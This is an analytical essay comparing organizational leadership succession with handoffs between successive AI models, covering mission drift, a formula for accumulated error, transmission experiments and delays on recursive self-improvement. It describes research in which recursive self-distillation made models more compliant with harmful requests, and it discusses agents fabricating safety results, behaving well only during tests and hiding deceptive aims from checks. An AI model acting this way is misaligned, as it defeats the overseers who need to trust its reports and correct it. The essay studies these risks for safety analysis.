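# Differences between leadership succession in organizations and AI handoffs to successor models

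## The two processes and the argument from one to the other

Leadership succession is the replacement of an organization's leader by another person, as when a company's board appoints a new chief executive or a charity's founder retires and a deputy takes over. Every organization that outlives its founder goes through it. The new leader may want something slightly different from what the old one wanted, and over several successions the organization's aims can move far from its founding purpose. This is usually called mission drift. For example, a charity might begin by lending money to poor farmers and, thirty years and four directors later, lend mostly to shopkeepers, who repay more reliably. This can happen without any director deciding to abandon the farmers, if each makes changes that seem sensible at the time.

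Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now also face a succession problem. They replace their models several times a year, and current models do a growing part of the work of building the next ones. An AI handoff is the point at which one model's work, including building and checking further models, passes to a newer model. Alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend, corresponds to a leader's loyalty to the mission. If AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Nobody has yet observed a long chain of this kind, so some people look to organizations to predict whether alignment would survive one.

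### Handing over authority and handing over work

The word "handoff" covers two events that are easy to confuse. In one, people hand authority to an AI. By a workable criterion, this has happened when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) do most of a developer's internal software research and human oversight no longer has much effect on whether the result is safe. It can happen without an announcement. For example, a researcher whose agents finish ten thousand four-hour tasks every day might still approve each release, but would have authority only on paper if she could not notice the agents fabricating safety results. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) compares this with a judge deciding on bail after a computer program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple program in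 a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI's endorsement of an even more capable one.

The other event is the passing of work from one AI to the next. This happens routinely today, as when a company moves its programmers from an older model to a newer one. The newer model takes over the work, but authority stays where it was. Succession in organizations resembles this second event more closely, because it also replaces an incumbent with another of the same kind. The transfer of authority from people to an AI is more loosely comparable to a founder giving up control to hired managers, and it may happen only once. Conitzer argues that if a developer fully automates alignment research, building the system that does it will be the last alignment work people ever do. The comparison with organizations matters most from then on, when models continue to replace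 one another and people can no longer judge what one model passes to the next.

A developer can arrange the transfer in three ways. In a one-time handoff, the developer builds a single AI system and entrusts it with the whole remaining task of creating safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In an iterated handoff, the system has the smaller task of building a more capable successor that deserves the same trust, and the successor then does the same. With an AI advisor, the developer asks a system whether people should trust it with one of the other two tasks, and may let it run experiments before it answers. Similarly, a chief executive who has nobody to run an important project could hire an experienced manager, hire a recruiter to find one (or to find another recruiter), or ask a credible friend who claims to be right for the job.

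In each form, the case for handing over requires the AI to be more capable than the people it replaces at everything the task involves, and more trustworthy than they are while doing it. Developers can check capability by fairly ordinary means, such as withholding two years of published research from a model's training and seeing whether it can rediscover the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because a system might behave well during tests in order to get the job. The advisor form is circular because an untrustworthy system could vouch for itself. It makes more sense as one check among several than as the only ground for trust. The organizational record is most useful for the iterated form, which alone requires a chain of successions. But even a one-time handoff ends with the creation of a new system, so it contains at least one succession.

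### How far practice has come

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic's in-house Anthropic Institute, reports that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the coding tool Claude Code appeared in February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. No model has yet designed and built its successor alone. People still supply the goals while Claude finds the methods, and the company reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals are worth choosing.

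An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows roughly where the boundary lay at that time. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a central problem for any AI handoff. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

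Evidence on research judgement is more mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model in April 2026 suggested a better move than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for its best model the previous November. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the answers in both cases. People therefore seem to keep control of direction partly because their best decisions are still better than the models', an advantage that may not last.

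Outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over about eleven weeks, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

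The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's interval at about 1.3 to 3, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Another of METR's findings is more relevant to handoffs than the speed. AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's own researchers described signs that it soon might, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

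*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much of the labour behind a new model is already done by older ones. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training and the quality of the algorithms. If capability is improving twice as fast only because of better algorithms, the algorithms must be improving at more than twice the old rate, perhaps two to three times. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. All of this is very uncertain, and self-reports often overstate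 gains. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, the handoff of work from model to model is far advanced, while authority remains with people whose share of the work is shrinking.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

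### From organizations to AI

The Anthropic Institute says it is unsure what would happen to alignment if models built their successors without people. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, and Anthropic warns that these rare faults could compound from model to model, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Anthropic says it is also possible that models will be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they find none. It offers no way to tell which outcome is more likely.

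Probably no one else can offer one. At an event Conitzer attended in October 2026, a working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The members filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they had different scenarios in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of present AI that stays mostly within computers, others an AI that runs factories and robots, and others an AI whose way of thinking people could not follow at all. They also had trouble agreeing on what counts as recursive self-improvement when people still carry out some of the steps. Conitzer believes we lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely results.

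Where there is no theory, people reach for precedents, and Conitzer does so too, with the bail judge and with a dog whose owner asks it whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Organizations are an attractive precedent because they have a long record of passing control from one holder to the next. The argument from that record has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Organizations show a certain pattern across successions.
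2. AI handoffs share the causes of that pattern.
3. Therefore AI handoffs will show the pattern too.

This argument can support either pessimism or optimism about AI handoffs. Pessimists point to organizations that drifted from their purpose. If capable, well-intentioned people could not keep a charity to its purpose through four directors, there is little reason to expect better from a chain of models that nobody fully understands. Optimists infer from organizations that kept their purpose through many successions that good design can do the same for AI. They add that each model might find and repair small faults in the next, and that whether faults then die out or accumulate depends on how fast they are repaired and introduced. A less comforting precedent on the optimistic side is Nicolae Ceaușescu, who stayed in power in Romania for nearly a decade after most of the country had come to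 hate him, because his opponents could not coordinate. The hope is that checks and balances could hold back a population of misaligned AI agents by making it similarly hard for them to coordinate.

Both versions of the argument draw on the same record, and more examples will not decide between them, because a pessimist can always add another organization that drifted and an optimist another that did not. The disagreement depends on the second premise. To settle it, one has to know why some organizations drifted and others did not, and whether the same causes are at work when one model takes over from another.

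### Which differences matter

AI models differ from human leaders in countless ways, and it would be too easy to reject the argument by listing them. Philosophers who study analogy have worked out some useful vocabulary for this. Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), describes an argument from analogy as one that begins with known similarities between a source (here, organizations) and a target (AI handoffs), notes a further feature of the source, and infers that the target has that feature or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 to set such arguments out in two columns, one for each domain. Applied to this case, the columns look like this:

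| | Succession in organizations | AI handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | A new leader takes over a predecessor's work | A new model takes over a predecessor's work |
| Similarity | The successor learns the purpose partly from what predecessors said and did | The successor takes shape partly through code and checks that predecessors produced |
| Difference | Leaders are living people | Models are software |
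| Inference | Aims drifted (or lasted) | Alignment will drift (or last) |

Hesse's horizontal relations run across the table and are the similarities and differences between the two domains. Her vertical relations run down a single column and include the causal connections between features of one domain. Horizontal similarities are easy to find. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that several have moons, and concluded that they too might have living inhabitants. The similarities were real, but they gave little idea of which features, if any, life depends on. Bartha cites the argument as an example of very weak support. At most it gave a reason to take the idea seriously, and the argument from organizations is no stronger if it rests on resemblance alone.

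The vertical relations also provide a test for differences between two cases. A difference, or disanalogy, matters only if it changes a cause of the predicted outcome. Bartha's entry has a good illustration from English and Scottish law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a customer who had fallen ill after drinking from a bottle containing a dead snail. The manufacturer could have foreseen that carelessness would cause harm, and the customer had no opportunity to inspect the drink first. A court later applied the principle to engineers whose negligent repairs had made a lift collapse. A lift has almost nothing in common with a bottle of ginger beer, but the reasons for liability were the same. The principle did not apply in another case, where a defective crane had injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.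 The lack of a chance to inspect was part of the reason for the rule, so this difference alone defeated the comparison.

Suppose the charity that stopped lending to farmers drifted because each director learned the founder's purpose from the previous director and passed on a slightly altered version. A purpose can change as it is passed on, whether between people or between models running on computer chips, so that difference is irrelevant by itself. It would matter if it changed how the purpose is passed on, for instance because developers can store a founding text and train every later model on it directly.

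Courts, donors and members can sometimes pull an organization back towards its purpose, and where they do, they help keep it on course. If a chain of AI models has nobody in that position, the difference bears directly on the second premise. It weakens the optimistic version of the argument but not the pessimistic one. The organizations that lasted may have depended on outside correction, while those that drifted in spite of it would presumably have drifted further without it.

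## How the pace and number of handoffs affect accumulated error

If a charity changes its director every seven years, its donors have much more time between handoffs to notice that the loans are going to shopkeepers than if it changes directors every two months. AI developers replace their models at closer to the two-month pace. Whether AI handoffs therefore accumulate far more error than successions in organizations depends on how much new error each handoff adds and how much of the old error remains at the next one.

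### A simple formula

Call the distance between what a leader or an AI pursues and the original aims its error. One number is a crude summary, because a charity can drift in several directions at once, but it is enough for an illustration. Suppose that a fixed share of the existing error survives from each handoff to the next, and that each handoff adds a fixed amount of its own. Then

error after a handoff = k × (error after the previous handoff) + d

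where k is the surviving share and d is the error per handoff. The values below are invented to show how the formula behaves. Let d = 1, and let the chain start without any error.

Suppose each handoff adds a new error d of 1, and the old error is multiplied by k before the next handoff. With k = 0.5, the total goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2, however long the chain becomes, because at 2 the half that disappears equals the new error. For any k below 1, the limit is d/(1 − k). With k = 1, nobody corrects anything, and the error after 20 handoffs is 20. With k = 1.1, the old error also grows by itself, and the total reaches about 57 after 20 handoffs and nearly 540 after 42. This growth could happen in an organization if a director who has drifted a little weakens the board that would have objected to the next change.

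These totals assume that all the errors are in the same direction. If they are random and independent, they partly cancel, and with k = 1 the typical error after 20 handoffs is the square root of 20, or about 4.5. If a charity's directors have unrelated enthusiasms, their changes to its work will partly cancel, but if they all find shopkeepers easier to deal with, the charity will move steadily away from the farmers.

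We can therefore infer little about accumulated error from the number of handoffs until we know k. If k is 0.5, the error is practically the same after a thousand handoffs as after ten, but if k is 1 or more, it grows with every handoff.

### What a short interval changes

Correction takes time, so k probably depends on how far apart the handoffs are. Donors read accounts, journalists investigate and courts hear cases (the next section looks at what does this work in organizations), and none of them works faster because the leader has changed. Suppose that outside correction removes error at a rate of 0.3 a year, which means that half of any error disappears in about 2.3 years. The surviving share is then

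k = exp(−0.3 × years between handoffs)

With seven-year tenures, k is about 0.12, so a new leader inherits very little of the predecessors' error, and the total settles at about 1.1. With two-month handoffs, k is about 0.95 and the total settles at about 20. The error is already above 5 after the first year, which includes only six handoffs.

But this calculation assumes that a handoff after two months adds as much error as one after seven years. A model that arrives after two months might differ from its predecessor much less than a new chief executive differs from the old one. Seven years contain 42 two-month intervals. If each two-month handoff adds only 1/42 as much error as a seven-year one, the total falls to about 0.5.

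| Interval | Error per handoff | Surviving share | Error just after a handoff | Average error over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven years | 1 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| Two months | 1 | 0.95 | 20.5 | 20 |
| Two months | 1/42 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The last column gives the average error over the whole interval, as correction wears it down. This average equals the error the chain adds per year divided by the yearly rate of correction, so it is the same for one large step as for 42 small ones. Small steps only avoid the peak that follows a change of leader. Pace therefore makes no difference to the average if faster handoffs are smaller in exact proportion. If they shrink by less than that, correction has to speed up to keep the average the same, by a factor of 42 if they don't shrink at all.

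Small steps accumulate less error than one large step when the errors are random. Forty-two independent errors of 1/42 typically add up to about 0.15, compared with an error of 1 from the single large step. If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 1, and the developer gains nothing by dividing the step. The benefit of small steps therefore depends on whether the errors in real chains tend to go in the same direction.

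The calculation also assumes that correction depends on elapsed time, but some correction happens at each handoff. A board questions every candidate before appointing one, and a developer tests every new model before releasing it. More handoffs bring more of this correction, so a shorter interval between them does not necessarily raise k. These checks help only to the extent that they detect a change of aims, and current alignment tests do so unreliably.

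### Tenures and releases

Chief executives of large listed companies stay for about seven years on average. A few stay for decades, which raises the average above the median.

For AI, the interval between successions depends on which models one counts. Anthropic tests each model it releases on the same task: making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The dates of these and similar tests roughly follow the releases. The company tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If only the best model counts, Anthropic had two successions in eleven months, or one about every five and a half months. If every new model counts, there was one about every two months, because the company's charts from June 2026 name seven Claude models newer than Opus 4. At these rates, roughly 15 to 45 models would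 follow one another during the tenure of an average chief executive.

A release is not yet a full AI handoff, though, because people retain authority and can keep the old model if they dislike the new one. Several of these models also work side by side, and a small, cheap one does not replace a large one just because it came out later. Most importantly for the formula, people decide anew what each model should be like, so an old model's faults can reach the new one only through its contributions, such as code, training data and reviews. For now, the release dates mainly indicate how short the interval between full handoffs could become.

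The gains in ability between models are not especially small, even when the models arrive only months apart. Opus 4 made the training code run about 3 times as fast, and Mythos Preview, eleven months later, made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic also reports that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model that arrives two months after its predecessor can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long, and one that arrives after five and a half months can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long. Companies rarely find a new chief executive who improves on the last one by nearly as much.

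A much more capable model might have the same aims as its predecessor, or better ones. Still, a developer that changes a model's abilities so much in two months can hardly assume that its aims have changed only 1/42 as much as they would between two human leaders. The developer would have to measure the change to confirm that. If research has also sped up, as METR estimates for Anthropic, there is a risk that handoffs will become more frequent while the change from one model to the next stays as large as before.

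### Chains of people

Nobody can estimate k from chief executive successions, which happen too rarely and for too many reasons at once. Psychologists have built shorter chains in the laboratory, and *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews their findings. In one design, a participant reads a text and writes down what they remember, the next participant does the same with that version, and so on. In another, a group works on a task while the experimenters replace its members one at a time, much like staff turnover in a business.

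Jacobs and Campbell used the second design in 1961. They relied on an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a completely dark room appears to move by a few centimetres. Sherif had shown in 1936 that people exaggerate the movement if confederates, who are secretly working with the experimenter, exaggerate it first. Jacobs and Campbell began with confederates in the group and gradually replaced them with people who did not know about the arrangement. Clear traces of the exaggerated norm remained for four or five generations after the last confederate had left. The estimates then drifted back to those of groups that had never included a confederate.

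The share of the exaggeration that survived each replacement, k, was well below 1. If the traces became undetectable at around a tenth of their original size, k was, as a guess, about 0.6. The norm weakened because each newcomer looked at the light for himself or herself. Since the correction came with replacements and not with the passing of time, faster turnover would have removed the error sooner. Faster turnover has the opposite effect when slow outside institutions do the correcting.

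Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot keep an arbitrary tradition alive against constant small changes in a more natural direction. A founder's purpose may seem as arbitrary to a newcomer as an exaggerated estimate, and it could fade in the same way until the members are doing what they would have done anyway. Weick and Gilfillan later gave groups a strategy for a task and tracked whether it lasted as the members changed. An easy strategy lasted for many generations, but groups soon dropped a more complicated one. Lending to farmers may well be a charity's equivalent of the complicated strategy.

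In 1977 Zucker repeated the experiment with the light, but gave participants instructions that stressed their membership of an organization. The arbitrary norm then passed from one generation to the next much more faithfully. The organizational setting made people more inclined to keep the norm they inherited, which in this case was false, but it would presumably have protected a good norm equally well. A developer faces the same difficulty if it trains new models to defer to the judgement of older ones, because deference preserves more of both the original aims and any errors.

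There is fairly clear evidence that people's errors tend to go in the same direction. In 1932 Bartlett asked English participants to pass on Native American folk tales. The tales became shorter and lost most of their details, and the participants left out the supernatural episodes that made no sense to them or replaced them with familiar events. In later experiments, stories gradually converged on gender stereotypes and other expectations the participants already had. Everyone in the chain tended to find the same things odd or forgettable, so the errors did not cancel out. An uncorrected chain of people is thus more like the steady drift that reaches 20 after 20 handoffs than the random drift that reaches 4.5, although the drift should slow down as the story comes to match what people expect.

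Retelling can also add information. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) describes chains of four generations that began with a text about two groups of imaginary creatures. The text stated that something was unsafe for one group, for example that purple berries were poisonous to them. Participants produced social norms that were not in the original texts as they passed them along.

Some chains of people improved instead. When groups built paper aeroplanes or spaghetti towers, later generations made planes that flew further and towers that stood taller. These participants could measure success without relying on what their predecessors believed. Mesoudi and Whiten caution that none of these studies checked how well a single person would have done with the same amount of practice, so it is unclear whether the chain itself caused the improvement.

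What predecessors hand over also matters. Schotter and Sopher had successive pairs of people play a game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Pairs who received advice and reasons from their predecessors settled into long-lasting conventions, while the choices of pairs who saw only what earlier players had chosen and earned kept fluctuating. An AI that learns its aims only from records of an older model's behaviour is in the position of the second group, though training an AI is very different from playing a two-player game.

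### Chains of models

Researchers have begun to run comparable chains with AI models. One method, self-distillation, trains a model on its own answers. The model first answers a request that comes with extra text, such as an instruction or a user's comment. Researchers then train it to give the same answer without that text. In recursive self-distillation, the newly trained model becomes the teacher for the next round.

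Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested this on two openly available 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4. They used 20 harmful requests, which the models initially refused or answered safely, and fixed, harmless extra text such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Afterwards they measured how often the models complied with 440 other unsafe requests. In the worst condition, which used "Excellent", compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. The models did as well as before on mathematics and following instructions, so a developer who ran only capability tests would not have noticed the change.

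Recursion alone did not make the models less safe. With "Do not help with my request" as the extra text, they became safer or stayed about as they were. Replacing the 20 harmful requests with random harmless ones also did no damage. But when the researchers picked harmless requests that would make a model less safe, training on them raised compliance to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. They then replaced the fixed text with comments from a simulated user who was instructed to accept refusals and who praised the first ones. Qwen3's compliance still rose, to as much as 64%. In tests on models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the problem was worse in larger models.

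Each round used one request and one answer to make one small adjustment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so a round was a much smaller change than a new model generation. The researchers also chose the stage of training at which the harmful scores were highest, so the percentages are peaks. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that small handoffs are always safe. The changes were tiny, but they tended in the same direction and nobody corrected them between rounds. In the formula, this corresponds to a very small d, a k near or above 1, and many steps.

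Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, studied a chain with monitoring. Their system improved the output of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters over up to 20 cycles, on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. After each cycle it calculated a drift index from changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the overall distribution of outputs. It stopped if the index rose above 0.44 or if other checks failed. Drift increased at first and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle, at about 0.35 for programming and mathematics and slightly higher for truthfulness. A chain with a surviving share of around one half would follow a similar path. Quality improved by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but truthfulness improved by only 3.8%. All 170 violations of the researchers' constraints occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half of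 them were fabrications.

This result is encouraging, but there are reasons for caution. The system stops every run that drifts past 0.44, so it is not very surprising that average drift stays below that level. Drift was still trending upward on 68 of the 189 tasks. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many runs settled down, with 173 of the 189 tasks in one place and 27.5% in another. The index measures how much the outputs have changed, which is a poor guide to whether the model's aims have changed. Still, the design checks for drift at every cycle, and a fast chain of handoffs needs correction that keeps up with it.

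### The argument for many small steps

Some AI safety researchers believe that an iterated handoff with many small steps is the safest way to reach very capable AI. Suppose a developer has an agent that can faithfully reproduce what an excellent human researcher would do in three months. The developer has it build an agent that can do six months' worth of work. The six-month agent builds a twelve-month agent, and so on. Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years.

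The advantage of small steps is that no agent has to judge a successor much more capable than itself. The successor works in conditions only slightly different from those in which its predecessor tested it, so it is unlikely to start behaving differently by accident. If it does behave differently, the most likely explanation is that it was pretending during the tests, and the older agent can concentrate on ruling that out. To check whether a six-month agent is as good as it seems, the older agent might have ten copies of itself work on the problem for three months each.

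The older agent does not need to control the newer one permanently. It can supervise the newer agent closely on short tasks, but then has to trust it to build the next one. By the end of the chain, the agents could easily do something other than what people want, so the people at the start depend on every agent in between being trustworthy.

Critics object that each handoff will introduce some error and that these errors will compound. In the terms used above, they expect a k of 1 or more. Supporters answer that trustworthy agents would watch for errors. They compare the process to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a small push. For example, the agents could create a varied population of successors that are likely to fail in different ways, so that they can notice and repair one another's faults.

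A basin of attraction is a range of starting points from which a process moves towards the same end state, and an error large enough to leave that range can keep growing. Suppose each handoff multiplies the existing error by k and adds new error d, which is normally 1. Suppose also that k is 0.5 while the error is below 5, because the agents are still honest enough to correct one another, and 1.1 above that. The error then settles at 2. But a single bad handoff that adds 5 instead of 1 would raise it to 6, and ordinary handoffs would then take it to 7.6, 9.4 and higher. If each handoff has a 1% chance of going this badly, the chance of at least one such failure is about 7% over seven handoffs and 34% over 42. Smaller steps are therefore safer only if they reduce the chance of a serious error per handoff by a larger factor than they increase the number of handoffs. Reaching 32 years by making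 each agent's range only a tenth longer than the last would take about 51 handoffs instead of seven.

Critics also doubt that the first agent would be aligned enough for later handoffs to correct its errors. If it is already hiding its aims, its checks on the second agent are worthless. Supporters largely agree and see preventing this as the main job left for people, but the two sides disagree about whether people can do it. If a developer catches an agent planning to deceive and trains it until the signs disappear, the agent may only have learned to hide them better. Supporters suggest discarding the agent and training another by a different method, so that the signs serve only as a test. This is better, but a developer who repeats it often enough with an imperfect test may still select an agent that passes without being more honest.

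The copies also pose a practical problem, because some work has to happen in sequence. Ten researchers with three months each cannot always do what one researcher can do in six. If they work one after another, each has to pass on everything important in notes. This adds a series of small handoffs inside the large one, with the kind of losses Bartlett observed. The research organization Ought once tried something similar with people, and critics of the proposal consider that attempt a failure. They also argue that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each member is safe.

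The experiments with chains raise a further doubt about the varied population, which helps only if the agents have different faults. Bartlett's participants had expectations in common, and Qwen3 and Phi-4, which come from different companies, both became more compliant under the same harmless cues. Agents that a single predecessor has built by similar methods seem at least as likely to share blind spots. The case for small steps is good if somebody can detect errors that run in the same direction in every member of the chain, but it leaves open who would do this.

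### Lengthening the interval

One remedy for handoffs that come too quickly for anyone to correct the errors is to delay them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that developers should slow down enough to steer safely, and he includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among five principles for a federal law. Under the proposal, which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between fully autonomous recursive self-improvement and the routine ways companies have used AI for years, such as writing code to filter data.

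Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter delay than Amodei recommends. For 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow. He thinks even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), links the gap between the 14 days and his recommendation to investors' pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models.

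With two-month handoffs, d = 1 and correction at 0.3 a year, the formula gives a rough estimate of 20 for the level at which error settles. If a wait lengthens every interval by 14 days, that level falls to about 17. It falls to about 11 with 60 days and about 9 with 90 days. These figures are optimistic about the benefit of waiting, because a wait may not lengthen the interval by its full amount. The company can carry on with the previous model while the newest one is held back, and the next model may arrive almost as soon as it would have anyway.

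Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has estimated how much such waits would slow AI progress. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that short waits add up when every handoff has one, just as small errors do.

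Extra time reduces error only if people use it to look for errors. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which gives a little evidence of how a developer uses such time. Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is harder to say what the equivalent of a security issue would be in a model's aims, or whether a company could find it in 14 days. Lifland welcomes the wait partly as practice in slowing down, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

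## What holds organizations to their mission when leaders change

Correcting an organization's drift depends on people, whereas the correction rate assumed above removes drift steadily without anyone having to act. Staff, directors, courts, donors, members and customers can all pull an organization back, but their powers are limited, they often have reasons not to act, and they do not all want the same thing. Nobody seems to have counted how often they succeed. The best evidence is a model of how staff pass on a culture and a few well-documented disputes. The disputes probably make correction look more effective than it is, since drift that nobody challenges is rarely recorded.

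### Staff who stay when the leader goes

When a charity's director retires, the staff who process its loans still come in the next morning. They know what the charity has always done, and they can object to a change or carry on as before. In 1991 the organizational researchers Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built a computer model of how a culture survives as people come and go. Each member has a score for how fully they share the values management wants. Managers hire people who fit to some degree, newcomers move towards the views of managers and colleagues, and people who fit badly are more likely to leave. In the simulations the culture usually settled at a stable level even as its members changed. Harrison and Carroll later applied the same three components (hiring, socialization and turnover) to cases as different as merged companies and terrorist organizations in *Culture and Demography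 in Organizations*.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Each person has a score for commitment to the founder's purpose, from 0 for indifference to 1 for full commitment. Each year, 10% of the staff leave, their replacements arrive with a score of 0.5, and everyone then moves a fifth of the way towards the leader's score. Under a fully committed leader, the average settles at 0.86. If 30% leave each year, it settles at 0.73, so even heavy turnover does only moderate damage.

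In this model, however, staff can delay a change of purpose but not reverse it. They move towards whatever the leader wants. If the committed leader's successor is indifferent to the purpose, the average falls by the same process from 0.86 to about 0.21 over a seven-year tenure. Half of the eventual change happens in about the first two years. Staff who ignored the new leader would hold out longer, but with 10% leaving each year, fewer than half of them would remain after seven years.

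The delay may be shorter because the people most attached to the old ways tend to leave first. When leaders of high-technology start-ups changed the founders' approach to employing people, more staff left, especially the most senior.

Staff can also act quickly and forcefully, though not always on the side one might expect. In November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board, which had the formal duty to protect the mission, gave way within days. Many of the employees may have believed that Altman served the mission better than the directors did, but they also held equity in the company, so their motives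 are hard to separate.

### Charters and staggered boards

A charter is a legal document that records the founder's purpose in fixed wording, so a director who takes over fifty years later can read the same sentence the first director read.

A mission statement is often too vague to hold an organization to its purpose. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the missions and legal structures of leading AI companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise to benefit humanity, and it is hard to think of a profitable product that would clearly violate that aim. Lévesque argues that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, even though Google is an ordinary corporation and the other two have special structures. A narrower purpose is easier to enforce but goes out of date. A court can then adapt it to the nearest workable alternative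 under a doctrine called cy-près, but someone has to bring the case and someone has to decide what counts as near.

Directors have more direct power because they can dismiss the leader. Many organizations stagger directors' terms so that nobody can replace the whole board at once. For example, a board might have nine directors who serve three-year terms, with three seats up for election each year. A group that wants to redirect the organization would then have to win two elections to get a majority.

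Staggered board terms are a good defense against a sudden takeover, but a patient leader can get around them. Over seven years every seat comes up at least twice, so a chief executive with influence over nominations can fill the board with sympathetic people without forcing a vote. The staggered terms then protect those people, because anyone who wants to restore the old purpose must also win two elections. Staggering preserves whatever is already in place, much as the instructions in Zucker's experiment made participants more faithful to a false norm.

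### A donor's family against a university

In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave $35 million to support graduate training for public service at Princeton University's Woodrow Wilson School. The money went into a separate foundation, with four directors appointed by Princeton and three by the family. For twenty years Marie's husband Charles chaired the board and could tell Princeton what the couple had intended. After he died in 1981, the university's president became chair.

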